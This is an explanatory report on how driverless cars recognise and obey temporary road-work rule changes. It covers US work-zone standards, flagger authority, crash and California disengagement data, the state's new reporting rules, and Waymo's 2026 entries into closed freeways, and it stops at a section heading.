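# How autonomous agents should handle legitimate but unfamiliar changes to the rules of their environment

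## What a temporary rule change is and how road works announce one

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that pursues a goal without a person choosing each step. Its designers give it the normal rules of the place where it works, or it learns them: which lanes carry traffic, which files it may edit, which doors stay shut. Sometimes the people in charge of the place suspend those rules for a few hours or weeks. The best-documented case is driverless cars at road works, where a crew closes lanes, puts up signs that contradict the car's map and posts a worker to direct traffic by hand. Road agencies specify in great detail how such changes should look, so road works are a good case for studying how an agent should handle them.

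### The basic terms

A car waits at a red light. A flagger, a worker who directs traffic, stands beside the light holding an eight-sided paddle on a pole, with its red STOP face toward the car. The light stays red while the flagger turns the pole so that the orange SLOW face points at the car, and beckons with the free hand.

An **authorised rule change** is a change to what road users may or must do, made for a limited place and time by someone with the power to make it. The driver is facing one if the road agency has put this flagger in charge of this approach for the day. **Noise** looks like a rule change, but nobody has to obey it. Examples include a paddle that the crew left leaning on a fence, a stray cone, a sensor error or a prankster in a fluorescent vest.

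An agent can make two kinds of error. A **missed change** is carrying on under the old rule when an authorised change is in force, as when the car sits at the red light while the flagger waves it on. A **false alarm** is acting on a rule change that does not exist, as when the car drives through the red light because a passer-by is carrying a paddle. Which error does more harm depends on whether the change lets traffic go or stops it. When the change lets traffic go, a missed change delays the car, while a false alarm can send it into cross traffic. When a flagger shows STOP beside a green light, the missed change is the more dangerous error.

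Most terms for driverless cars come from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. An **automated driving system (ADS)** is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. A robotaxi has an ADS, but a lane-keeping aid that needs a watchful driver does not count as one.

The **operational design domain (ODD)** is the set of conditions under which an ADS is designed to operate, such as road types, places and weather. A company can exclude work zones from the ODD, but a crew can set one up within minutes on a street the ODD includes, and the car may detect it only on arrival.

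A **minimal risk condition** is a stable stopped state that an ADS reaches when it cannot or should not continue the trip. How much risk remains depends on where the car stops. A car stopped in the only open lane past an excavation leaves more risk than one stopped on a wide shoulder.

**Remote assistance** is advice or confirmation that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle without steering it. At the junction above, an assistant could look through the car's cameras and confirm that the flagger has released the lane, while the ADS continued to drive.

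### The four areas of a work zone

A work zone is a stretch of road where construction, maintenance or utility work alters the normal traffic rules. Temporary traffic control means the signs, cones, barriers, arrow boards and flaggers that announce and enforce the altered rules. The main American text on it is the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), Part 6 of the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), 11th edition. Its provisions fall under four headings: "Standard" for what a road authority shall do, "Guidance" for what it should do, "Option" for what it may do, and "Support" for explanation. Developers of driverless cars need to distinguish these, because only a Standard describes a cue that ought to be there every time.

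FHWA describes a typical zone as four areas in a row. In the advance warning area, drivers learn what lies ahead. A single sign or a flashing light on a truck may be enough, but fast roads get a series of signs. For three signs on a freeway, the recommended minimum distances put the nearest sign 1,000 feet before the transition, the next 1,500 feet further back, and the farthest 2,640 feet (half a mile) beyond that. A car going 65 mph passes the first of these signs 5,140 feet, or about 54 seconds, before the road changes. On a low-speed urban street, each of the three distances is only 100 feet, which gives a driver going 25 mph about eight seconds.

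In the transition area traffic leaves its normal path, usually along a taper, a slanting line of cones or drums that closes the lane gradually. The activity area comes next and contains the work space, the traffic space (the part of the road still open) and often a buffer space, a strip where nobody should work or park equipment, so that a stray vehicle has some room to recover. FHWA suggests using stopping distance, which is 645 feet at 65 mph, to set the length of a buffer along the road. In the termination area traffic returns to its normal path, sometimes along a downstream taper of 50 to 100 feet and past an END ROAD WORK sign.

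Both of those closing cues are optional. The FHWA defines a work zone as running from the first warning sign or flashing light to the END ROAD WORK sign or the last device. Without the sign, the zone ends at the last cone, and the only evidence that it was the last is that no more follow. An agent therefore has much better evidence of when the temporary rules begin than of when they end.

### How long a taper has to be

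A merging taper, which closes a lane, needs the most length. Iowa DOT's *Tapers*, from the state transportation department's design manual, gives the reason: vehicles travelling side by side must adjust their speeds and fit into one lane before the transition ends. FHWA derives the minimum length from two formulas:

- L = WS, at 45 mph or more
- L = WS²/60, at 40 mph or less

L is the taper length in feet, W the width of the sideways offset in feet, and S the speed in mph. The road authority can set S to the posted limit, the traffic speed it expects, or the off-peak 85th-percentile speed before the work began (the speed that 85 percent of drivers stayed at or below). For a 12-foot lane at 65 mph, L = 12 × 65 = 780 feet. At 40 mph, L = 12 × 1,600/60 = 320 feet, which matches the table the City of San José publishes for work on its streets.

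| Speed | Formula | Merging taper for a 12-foot lane | Time to drive its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | WS²/60 | 125 feet | 3.4 seconds |
| 40 mph | WS²/60 | 320 feet | 5.5 seconds |
| 45 mph | WS | 540 feet | 8.2 seconds |
| 65 mph | WS | 780 feet | 8.2 seconds |

The last column is the taper length divided by the speed. With L = WS, the speed cancels out, so a driver who follows the taper always has 8.2 seconds to move 12 feet sideways. With the other formula, the driver has less time at lower speeds.

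FHWA also advises that the gap between cones in a taper, in feet, should not exceed the speed limit in mph, so a 780-foot taper on a 65 mph road needs at least 13 cones, and a 320-foot taper on a 40 mph road needs at least nine. A slanting line of that many cones is unlikely to be an accident, so a taper is far better evidence of a real closure than any single cone.

For a 12-foot lane at 45 mph, the quadratic formula would give 405 feet instead of the 540 feet given by the other formula. The federal table has no formula for speeds from 41 to 44 mph, although a measured speed could easily fall in that range. States handle these speeds differently. TxDOT's *Pavement Taper Lengths*, a Texas rule for permanent tapers, applies the quadratic formula to everything below 45 mph, while the State of Delaware's *Delaware Administrative Code* applies it only up to 40 mph. For a 12-foot lane at 42 mph,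 the Texas rule gives about 353 feet and the Delaware rule gives 504 feet.

A lane that moves sideways without a merge gets a shifting taper. FHWA recommends about half of L for this taper, and about a third of L for a closed shoulder. Delaware allows anything from half of L to the full L for a shift, and prefers the full length on state-maintained roads. A 12-foot shift at 65 mph could therefore have a taper of 390 feet in one state and 780 feet in Delaware, which is as long as the taper for a closed lane. Software that used taper length to tell whether a lane was ending or shifting would mistake the Delaware shift for a closure.

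Making a taper longer does not resolve uncertainty either. FHWA warns that overlong tapers encourage drivers to delay changing lanes, and the real test of a taper is to watch how drivers behave once it is in place.

### Colours, shapes and arrow boards

Orange is the colour of temporary traffic control in the United States. Under FHWA rules, temporary warning signs are normally orange diamonds with black lettering, temporary guide signs are also black on orange, and cones are mostly orange. Signs at a crash or another incident may have a fluorescent pink background. The stripes on a barricade slope downward towards the side on which traffic should pass.

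Temporary signs that change the law mostly keep their usual colours. A sign for a temporary speed limit or ban on left turns must meet the same design rules as a permanent one, so it usually has a white background. A camera system that searches for orange will find the work zone but may miss the new rule. The standard orange diamond for warning signs also has exceptions. Existing yellow warning signs may stay up if they still apply, crews may use yellow ones in an emergency if they have no others at hand, and signs may be rectangular where space is short.

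An arrow board is a black panel with yellow lamps, on a trailer or a truck. The size meant for fast, busy roads must be legible from a mile away. A flashing arrow or a row of chevrons directs traffic to merge in the direction it points, a double arrow allows a merge to either side, and a caution pattern gives no direction. FHWA gives the arrow an unusually narrow meaning. Crews may show it only for a closed lane on a road with several lanes in one direction, and never for a lane that merely shifts. For work on the shoulder, or for one closed lane on a two-lane, two-way road, they must use the caution pattern. Each closed lane needs its own board, and for a stationary closure the board should stand on the shoulder where the merging taper begins.

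### Flaggers, and who may change the rules

FHWA prescribes the flagger's movements. To stop traffic, the flagger faces it, holds the STOP face out at arm's length and raises the free palm above shoulder level. To release stopped traffic, the flagger shows the SLOW face and beckons with the free hand. To slow moving traffic, the flagger shows the same SLOW face and keeps the free hand still, or moves it up and down with the palm facing the ground. At the junction, the SLOW face means "go" only when the flagger also beckons, so an agent has to read both the paddle and the free hand.

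Flaggers reserve red flags for emergencies. When using one, a flagger signals drivers to proceed without any device, by lowering the flag out of their view and beckoning. A remote-controlled device that replaces a flagger can release traffic with a flashing yellow lamp, never a green one. On narrow roads, some crews also use a method that a driverless car can't follow because it has nobody to take a flag. The crew hands a red flag to the driver of the last vehicle entering a one-lane section, who delivers it to the flagger at the far end as proof that the lane is clear.

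The power to change the rules comes from the public body with jurisdiction over the road, or from the owner of a private road open to the public. FHWA makes that body responsible for the plan and the devices and requires it to authorise every regulatory sign. It should also approve any change a contractor wants to make to the plan before the change is made. Flaggers should have training, and everyone who works in the zone must wear high-visibility clothing. Except in an emergency, a warning sign must stand ahead of every flagger station, so an approaching car can check for one. If the sign is missing, the flagger is either dealing with an emergency or should not be there.

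The arrangements are looser at a crash. Responders may start with whatever cones and signs they have, as long as these create no new hazard. FHWA recommends that only qualified flaggers or uniformed police direct traffic by hand. At minor incidents, which last under half an hour, the people on the scene control traffic, typically police and tow-truck crews.

People who hold the same paddle can also have different powers. FHWA's *MUTCD 2009 Edition* (2024), a mark-up of the older manual with the 11th edition's changes, bars adult school crossing guards from directing traffic the way police do, so a guard can stop a car but cannot wave it through a red light. Guards choose a suitable moment to create a gap in traffic by stepping into the road and holding up a paddle with STOP on both sides, to show that people are about to cross and that every vehicle must stop.

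Very little of this authority is visible from a moving vehicle. A cone or drum may carry the name and telephone number of the agency or contractor, but FHWA restricts them to a non-reflective area no more than two inches high. A vest and a paddle don't prove authority either, because anyone can buy them. The driver, human or automated, has to judge from the arrangement as a whole unless an outside source is available, such as a road agency's electronic feed of current work zones.

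### Which instruction wins

Whether the car at the junction may drive through the red light depends on which instruction takes priority. The chapters of Part 6 on signs, signals, flaggers and incidents give no general ranking of officer, flagger, signal, sign and marking. In the United States, the ranking comes mainly from state traffic law, and FHWA settles a few specific conflicts.

In Washington State, for example, section 46.61.050 of the Revised Code of Washington requires drivers to obey official traffic control devices, such as signals, signs and markings, unless a traffic or police officer directs otherwise. Section 46.61.015 forbids anyone to refuse a lawful direction from an authorised flagger, a police officer or a firefighter. It does not mention red lights, and the word "lawful" leaves open whether a flagger has the power to send traffic through a working red light. Crews can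 avoid the problem by having the signal switched off or set to flash, or by asking for a police officer.

The usual working order is therefore officer, flagger, signal, temporary sign, permanent marking. It is firm at the top and the bottom and softer in between:

| Conflict | What the driver follows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer against a signal, sign or marking | The officer | State law, such as section 46.61.050 in Washington |
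| Flagger against a signal | The flagger, if the flagger's authority extends to the signal | State law, such as section 46.61.015 in Washington, without an express ranking |
| Signal against a temporary sign | Usually both: a green light does not reopen a closed road | No general rule in Part 6 |
| Temporary against permanent regulatory sign | The temporary sign | FHWA, section 6G.03 |
| Cones and temporary signs against old lane markings | The cones and signs | FHWA, sections 6A.02 and 6J.02 |

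FHWA requires crews to remove or cover a permanent regulatory sign that conflicts with a temporary one, so drivers should seldom see both. For work that stays in place for more than three days, crews should also remove lane markings that no longer apply, and covering them with black paint does not count as removal. In shorter work, the old lines may stay visible if other devices emphasise the right path. A car can therefore meet painted lines that lead straight into a row of cones even when the crew has done everything correctly. An agent that treated the contradiction as noise would miss the change.

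### Other countries

Much of Europe follows two treaties concluded in Vienna in 1968. The Convention on Road Traffic contains the ranking that Part 6 lacks. Article 6 places the instructions of authorised officials directing traffic above signals, signs, markings and the general rules of the road, and Article 5 places light signals above signs that regulate priority. National law determines whether a road worker counts as an authorised official. Under the companion Convention on Road Signs and Signals, European countries warn of road works with a digging figure in a red-bordered triangle, rather than the orange diamond used in the United States.

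In Germany, temporary lane markings at road works are yellow, and under section 39 of the traffic regulations they cancel the white ones. The United States could not simply copy this, because yellow lines there already separate opposing directions of traffic.

British practice follows Chapter 8 of the Traffic Signs Manual, which covers road works and other temporary situations. British road workers hold a board with STOP on one face and GO on the other, whereas the American board uses SLOW, which has two meanings, instead of GO. Legal force comes from the Road Traffic Act 1988, in which section 35 covers directions from a constable or traffic officer and section 36 covers signs. A car that has learned the American system would have to learn the British signs, the British board and which people to obey in Britain.

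### What a machine can rely on

The American standard helps a machine most by repeating the warning in a predictable order. Before a closed lane on a freeway, a car will normally pass ROAD WORK AHEAD, then RIGHT LANE CLOSED, then a symbol for a lane that ends, then a flashing arrow, and then the taper. FHWA recommends that ROAD WORK AHEAD come first. For a closed lane on a multi-lane road, it requires the lane-closed sign, and also the merging taper unless the work is moving. If a truck hides one sign, or the sun briefly blinds a camera, four cues remain. The order also helps a machine rule out false cues, since a lone cone with nothing upstream probably doesn't mark a lane closure.

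Repetition protects against missing or misreading a cue, but much less against mistakes by the crew. The same people put out all five cues and may forget to collect them when they leave.

Other features of the standard also make work zones hard for a machine to recognize, and the largest is its deliberate reliance on human judgment. FHWA writes, "The key factor in promoting TTC zone safety is proper judgment" (TTC stands for temporary traffic control). Part 6 illustrates 54 typical layouts, which crews should alter to fit the site. They may lengthen the sign spacing, add devices, or leave out those marked optional. A system that compares the road with stored templates will therefore meet many legitimate zones that match none of them.

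The shortest changes can also have the fewest cues. For work of up to an hour on a shoulder, FHWA allows a single vehicle with flashing lights to replace all the signs and cones. In the middle of a junction, such a vehicle can replace just the cones. This makes sense for the crew, because setting out the devices often takes longer than the job and exposes workers to traffic while they do it. In mobile work, such as pothole patching, the zone and its warnings move along the road, so a location that a car reported ten minutes ago may already be wrong.

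The standard also relies on assumptions about human drivers. FHWA tells planners to assume that drivers slow down only if they clearly see a reason to, and advises against cutting the speed limit by more than 10 mph unless conditions at the site require it. Large cuts, such as 30 mph, make vehicle speeds vary more and increase the potential for crashes. An ADS that strictly obeys a sharply reduced limit while the drivers around it ignore it adds to that variation.

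Small differences between local rules accumulate. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026), the state transportation department's version of the manual, adds a minimum reflectivity for the flagger's paddle and recommends that a paddle on a rigid staff sit at least six feet above the pavement. City of San José guidance suggests 200 feet between warning signs on streets of 25 mph or less, twice the federal minimum for low-speed urban streets. The federal text also changes, and FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1* has already made technical corrections to the 2023 manual. An assessor who tests a vehicle against "the MUTCD" should record the edition, revision and state.

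FHWA requires crews to remove devices "as soon as practical" once they are no longer needed, and to remove or cover those that don't apply while work pauses. It also recommends routine inspections by day and by night. But "practical" allows for delay, and drivers may reach an outdated device before an inspector does. A closure looks much the same to a driver whether the crew is on a break or finished the work last week.

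## Estimate the risk from crash and disengagement records

An assessor can use police crash reports and California's disengagement reports to estimate how dangerous it is to misread a work zone. The police reports are plentiful and fairly consistent, but nearly all of them describe crashes among human drivers. The disengagement reports, which companies filed every year until the state dropped them in 2026, describe moments when an automated test car stopped driving itself. Each company wrote these reports in its own way, and very few mention road works.

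### Crashes among human drivers

Crashes in American work zones killed 891 people and injured 37,701 in 2022, according to National Safety Council figures cited in *User Experience of Navigating Work Zones with Automated Vehicles* (North Dakota State University, 2025). These figures include crashes on the way in or out of a zone that its traffic or controls helped to cause. Deaths rose by 50 percent between 2013 and 2022, with a peak of 954 in 2021, but the rise had levelled off by 2023, when about 900 people died. Work zones account for about 2 percent of US road deaths.

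Construction zones accounted for 528 of the deaths in 2022, maintenance zones for 49 and utility zones for nine. The kind of work was not recorded for the other 305, so these figures can't show whether short maintenance and utility jobs are safe or just badly recorded. This matters because FHWA often allows the fewest signs for these jobs.

Roughly four in five people killed in work zones are drivers or passengers, and the rest are mainly pedestrians, cyclists and workers. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recorded 1,844 worker deaths at road construction sites from 2003 to 2017, or about 123 a year. Some of those workers were killed by their own crew's trucks and machines, so the total is not a count of workers killed by passing traffic.

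Totals also don't show whether a work zone makes a given road more dangerous, so researchers compare the same road before and during the work. *Effects of Work Zone Presence on Injury and Non-Injury Crashes* (Khattak, Khattak and Council, 2002) made this comparison for freeway work zones in California. The crash rate rose from 0.65 to 0.79 per million vehicle-kilometres, an increase of 21.5 percent. Longer zones and longer projects had more crashes.

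That average covers every hour of a project, including when the crew is away. *Traffic Safety Evaluation of Nighttime and Daytime Work Zones* (Ullman et al., 2008) analyzes those hours separately for freeway projects in four states. While crews were at work with lanes closed, crashes exceeded the expected number by more than 60 percent, both by day and at night. The extra danger is therefore greatest when the temporary rules differ most from the usual ones.

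*Distribution and Characteristics of Crashes at Different Work Zone Locations in Virginia* (Garber and Zhao, 2002) classifies 1,484 crashes by location. About 70 percent happened in the activity area, but that area can run for miles, so this doesn't prove it is riskier per mile than the approach. Rear-end collisions were the most common type overall. Sideswipes made up a larger share of crashes in the transition area, where traffic merges, than in the advance warning area.

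In FHWA's summaries for recent years, about 30 percent of fatal work-zone crashes involved a large truck or bus, and speeding contributed to about a third. Between a fifth and a quarter were rear-end collisions. A fast driver has less time to react to a queue of stopped traffic and hits it harder. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, so a car carries about twice as much energy at 65 mph as at 45 mph.

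These figures don't measure the harm caused by missed changes, because police reports rarely show whether a driver misunderstood a closure or understood it and was looking at a phone. But they do help compare the risk of missing a change with the risk of a false alarm. An ADS that brakes hard for a closure that doesn't exist puts a slow vehicle in front of drivers who don't expect one, so designers can't assume that braking is safe. Rear-end collisions are already the main type of work-zone crash. They also made up 58 percent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, according to research quoted in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

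### What California's disengagement reports recorded

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to test automated cars on public roads. Under rules from 2014, every company with a testing permit had to report its disengagements once a year. The California State Assembly paper says a disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car with no driver, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

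The reports left out a great deal of driving. Companies did not have to file them for vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. Tests on private roads, in other states and in simulators did not count either. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) covers the year to November 2025. By comparison, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, and its paid trips were not in the reports.

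Each entry recorded the company, vehicle, date, kind of road and who ended the autonomous driving. The company described the cause in its own words. The DMV supplied no list of causes and no box to tick for road works.

*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023 for the US Department of Transportation. Companies filed 8,216 reports in 2022 and 6,562 in 2023. Human drivers started 86 percent of the disengagements, many of them out of caution, because they had instructions to take over if in any doubt.

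The 14,778 reports contained only 542 distinct descriptions because companies pasted the same sentences into many reports. Apple filed 73 percent of the reports in 2022 and 49 percent in 2023. Bosch, which joined in 2023, supplied 137 of that year's 304 distinct descriptions, most of them about problems with controlling the vehicle. Test drivers wrote the descriptions from prompts that their companies gave them, and some companies changed the prompts between the two years.

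Khan and colleagues sorted the descriptions into 38 causes in seven categories. The most common cause, a wrong prediction of what another road user would do, accounted for about 24 percent of the reports with a known cause. Mapping discrepancy was among the five causes prominent in both years, accounting for 8 percent of reports in 2022 and 4 percent in 2023.

"Construction zone", one of the 38 causes, appears to account for 22 reports in 2022 and five in 2023, or about one report in 540. Even if those counts are slightly off, the number is small, because its whole category had only 142 reports in 2022 and 60 in 2023.

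The construction count is a minimum, so a low count doesn't show that test cars seldom had trouble at road works. Suppose a crew shifts a lane and the car follows its map towards the cones until the test driver grabs the wheel. Depending on the company's prompts, the cause might be reported as the map, lane detection, object detection or the planned path, all of which are separate causes in the study.

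Khan and colleagues list construction zones among "non-ADS factors", together with obstacles in the road and illegal manoeuvres by other drivers. But an authorised lane closure is a rule that the ADS ought to recognise and follow, so failing to do so is a shortcoming of the ADS itself.

Other studies of the California reports have similar gaps. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) sorts about 39,000 disengagements from 2018 to 2022 into six classes, none of them for construction. The largest class, "operator takeover", covers 39 percent of disengagements and identifies who acted but not why.

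An earlier study, which Khan and colleagues summarise, did list construction among the causes of disengagements from 2014 to 2018. It started with 159,840 disengagements but set aside about 147,000 because two companies had given "operator takeover" as the reason every time a human stepped in. It also left out disengagements caused by the car being outside its ODD. If a company's ODD excluded work zones, this exclusion would have removed the cases that matter most here.

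### Videos of Tesla and Waymo cars at road works

Passengers and bystanders have filmed some of what the official reports leave out. The North Dakota State researchers searched YouTube for videos from 2018 to 2024 whose titles mentioned both a work zone and an automated car. They excluded videos by the companies and kept 38 that had narration, captions or subtitles. They used an OpenAI language model to help find 117 strengths and 105 challenges in the videos and group them into six areas. The model's choice of area matched the researchers' choice in 89 percent of cases.

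| Area | Strengths | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and planning | 38 | 15 |
| Perception | 30 | 30 |
| Control and speed | 28 | 12 |
| Road layout, signs and navigation | 14 | 25 |
| Interaction with people, and human takeovers | 7 | 21 |
| Weather | 0 | 2 |

Apart from weather, which rarely came up, the cars did worst at following altered layouts and dealing with people, and they need both skills to get past a flagger beside a coned-off lane.

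Only eight of the 38 videos show an ADS, and all eight are of Waymo cars. The other 30 show Tesla's Autopilot or its supervised Full Self-Driving, which need a watchful driver and so don't count as ADSs. This weakens the comparison between the companies. The researchers report that layout and navigation made up 37.5 percent of Waymo's challenges (six events) and 21 percent of Tesla's. They suggest that Waymo depends more on its maps, which may be right, but six events are weak evidence for it.

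The individual episodes are more useful than the totals. In San Francisco, a Waymo car waited while a crew held up a stop sign and drove on when the sign changed to "slow". Another stopped at the edge of an open trench until a worker put cones in front of it, and then it reversed and steered away. In Tempe, Arizona, a third accelerated to 50 mph in a work zone with a 35 mph limit and failed to stop at a red light. The car at the trench was obviously in trouble and people came to help, but the car in Tempe showed no sign of difficulty, and its behaviour is on record only because somebody filmed it.

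The ratio of 117 strengths to 105 challenges is not a success rate, because people upload what impresses or alarms them. One title in the sample describes a Tesla handling a construction zone "Like a CHAMP!!", and another describes a driverless car that "Gets Stuck". Uneventful trips rarely reach YouTube, and neither do missed changes that nobody noticed. The researchers acknowledge the selection bias and add that most of the videos come from the United States and show driving in clear daylight.

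The same bias affects the users' opinions. The paper gives the share of positive reactions as 74 percent in one part and 68 percent in another, and its breakdown by company supports the lower figure. Reactions were positive in 77 percent of the Tesla videos but in three of the eight Waymo videos. A Tesla driver who films a test can take over when something goes wrong, but a Waymo passenger cannot.

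The paper also cites Khan and colleagues for the claim that construction zones are a key factor in disengagements. This overstates the evidence, which is about 27 reports out of more than 14,000.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

A failure rate for work zones is a simple fraction:

failure rate = work zones handled wrongly ÷ work zones encountered

California's reports can't show how often test cars disengage per work zone, because companies reported the miles they drove but not the number of work zones they met. In 2022 the cars drove about 5.1 million miles, by Kohanpour and colleagues' count, and 22 disengagements were listed under the construction category, or one per 232,000 miles. If the cars met a work zone every ten miles, they passed about 510,000 of them and disengaged in one out of 23,000. If they met one only every 1,000 miles, they passed about 5,100 and disengaged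 in one out of 232.

The numerator is just as uncertain. Companies blamed mapping discrepancies for 682 disengagements in 2022. If only a tenth of those happened at road works, they would add 68 cases to the 22 and roughly quadruple the estimated rate.

Early takeovers make the records even harder to interpret. A test driver who sees cones and takes the wheel 200 feet before the taper never finds out what the car would have done. The report makes the ADS look worse than it is if the car was about to merge correctly, but it records a serious error as a precaution if the car was about to drive through the cones.

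Companies also used their own definitions of what they had to report. To account for early takeovers, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the driver and disregarded disengagements where the car would have caused no harm. This is a sensible way to estimate crashes, but it works less well for missed changes. A car that drives through an empty closed lane hits nothing, so a simulation that checked only for collisions would not flag the mistake.

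For the same reasons, trends over time are weak evidence of changes in risk. By Kohanpour and colleagues' totals, California's test cars averaged one disengagement every 157 miles in 2019 and one every 615 miles in 2022. But companies joined and left the programme in between, and Apple filed nearly three-quarters of the 2022 reports, so that year's statewide figure mostly reflects Apple's cars.

An assessor who needs a real rate has to ask the company for a log of every work zone its cars entered. The assessor should compare that log with the road agency's record of where and when lanes were closed, because a car can't record a work zone it failed to detect.

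### What California collects instead

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV finalised new regulations that ended disengagement reporting. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of an automated driving system's safety, because many are voluntary or routine. Manufacturers had made the same argument and collectively opposed any expansion of the old reports. They will instead have to submit monthly data on hard braking, system failures, immobilised vehicles and miles driven, starting 120 days after the regulations take effect. That would be late August 2026 if the regulations took effect on the day they were finalised.

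**Hard braking.** The regulations that California DMV adopted define a reportable braking event by four conditions:

- The ADS slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph).
- The deceleration exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
- The car is in autonomous mode on a public road.
- The posted speed limit is 35 mph or higher.

Five metres per second squared is about half the acceleration of gravity. A car braking at that rate from 35 mph would stop in about three seconds.

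The department chose this threshold to keep harmless braking out of the data, since a car that slows down for good reason might otherwise look dangerous. It limited the rule to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. As a result, the data may omit a car that brakes hard for a stray cone on a 25 mph street. According to the Assembly's paper, the rule also applies only to vehicles under a testing permit, not to cars in commercial service.

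Each report must name the type of object that made the ADS brake, and "no recognized object" is one of the options, which could help identify false alarms. But the department dropped a proposal that companies describe everything that contributed to each event, because it would have taken too much manual work. A report may therefore show that the car braked for an object on the road, but not whether it was a stray cone or the first cone of a taper.

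**System failures.** A company must report every case in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. It must choose the cause from a list that includes construction, and it must report the failure regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened. For work zones, the last two requirements clearly improve on the old reports.

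How much these records help depends on what counts as a malfunction. Khan and colleagues summarise a study of California's 2021 reports that separated faults, such as a software or hardware breakdown, from insufficiencies, in which the system works as built but isn't good enough (it misses an object, for example, or makes a wrong prediction). The study attributed 69 percent of disengagements to insufficiencies and 14 percent to faults.

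A driving system that steers towards a closed lane with high confidence has probably not malfunctioned, so if companies report only faults, most such cases will be missing from the public record. The definition can be read more broadly, because it includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

**Immobilised vehicles.** An immobilisation happens when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Companies must report where and when it happened, how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked emergency vehicles. They don't have to give the cause, so a car stuck among cones will look the same in the records as one with a flat tyre.

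Until now, the DMV learned of such stoppages only from social media and the news. During a blackout that knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Many of those stops might not count under the new definition, because the cars eventually finished their trips.

On balance, the DMV had good reason to give up the old reports, which contained almost no reliable information about road works. The best argument against the change is that disengagements recorded the judgement of test drivers, who could see that the car was about to do something wrong even when it had detected no problem. Two of the new measures, hard braking and immobilisation, depend on the car's behaviour, and a car that has misunderstood the rules may neither brake hard nor get stuck.

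### Would the new data reveal a smooth drive into a closed lane?

A driverless car that fails to recognise a taper at night could pass between two cones, drive along the closed lane at a steady 45 mph and rejoin traffic half a mile later without touching anything. Even if no workers are in the lane, this is a serious missed change, but it would probably not appear in California's new data.

| Record | When the drive would appear in it |
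|---|---|
| Hard braking | Never, because the car doesn't brake |
| Immobilised vehicle | Only if the car gets stuck |
| System failure | Only if a test driver is on board and takes over, and the company considers it a malfunction |
| Crash report | Only if the car hits something |
| Police notice | Only if an officer sees it and writes it up |

Since July 1, 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The Assembly's paper criticises the arrangement because the notice carries no specified penalty and it is unclear what the DMV would do with it.

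The DMV can also demand information from a company after a credible report of an incident, including one the public posts online. In practice, someone has to witness a smooth error for it to be discovered. A patrol car may be parked at a large freeway closure, but probably not beside a utility crew's cones at three in the morning. The danger is real, since Waymo's cars drove into closed freeways in 2026.

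A more reliable check would compare the routes the cars drove with the road agency's record of closed lanes. The new monthly reports aren't detailed enough for this. They give coordinates only for cars that braked hard, broke down or got stuck. Those coordinates have four decimal places, a precision of about 11 metres, which is enough to identify a road but not a lane. For all other driving, the reports give only the number of miles.

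## Study a failure: Waymo's entries into closed freeways in 2026

Waymo's driverless cars drove into closed freeway work zones in Phoenix in April 2026 and in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. The company recalled its driving software, changed it and sent the cars back to the freeways. In November three more cars entered a closure, and California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways.

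The fullest record of the first two episodes is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that Waymo completed for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. It gives exact dates and committee decisions but only a sentence or two on how the software went wrong.

### Phoenix in April, the Bay Area in May

The first event in the report happened in Phoenix on April 11, and five more followed there on April 19. In these events Waymo cars failed to recognise signs for a closed ramp, drove past them and entered scheduled freeway work zones. On April 20 the company's Field Safety Committee began to review the events. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures. The report doesn't give the restriction's end date or the cities it covered.

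On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes closed for construction by driving between the cones from the adjacent lane. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who posted on X the next day that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". The passenger's clip is mostly audio, so it is weak evidence of how the car moved.

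The two episodes required different skills. In Phoenix, a car that read the ramp sign or had the road agency's schedule could have chosen another route before it reached the freeway. In the Bay Area, the cars had to stay in an open lane beside a row of cones. Waymo's April measures seem to have focused mainly on learning about closures in advance, which would not have stopped a car from steering between cones it was already driving past.

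Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. It's unclear from the report whether the cars went wrong at the same spot, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same layout. An assessor might therefore treat seven entries on one day as closer to one failure than to seven. If somebody notices the first entry in time, the operator can also warn the whole fleet before other cars repeat the mistake, a chance it wouldn't have with seven human drivers.

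Waymo's committee met again on May 19 and restricted freeway driving until the company could find and address the root causes. In Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, a spokesperson said the company was integrating "recent technical learnings" into the software and expected to resume the routes soon. The Safety Board, a higher body, asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8.

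### The two causes in the recall report

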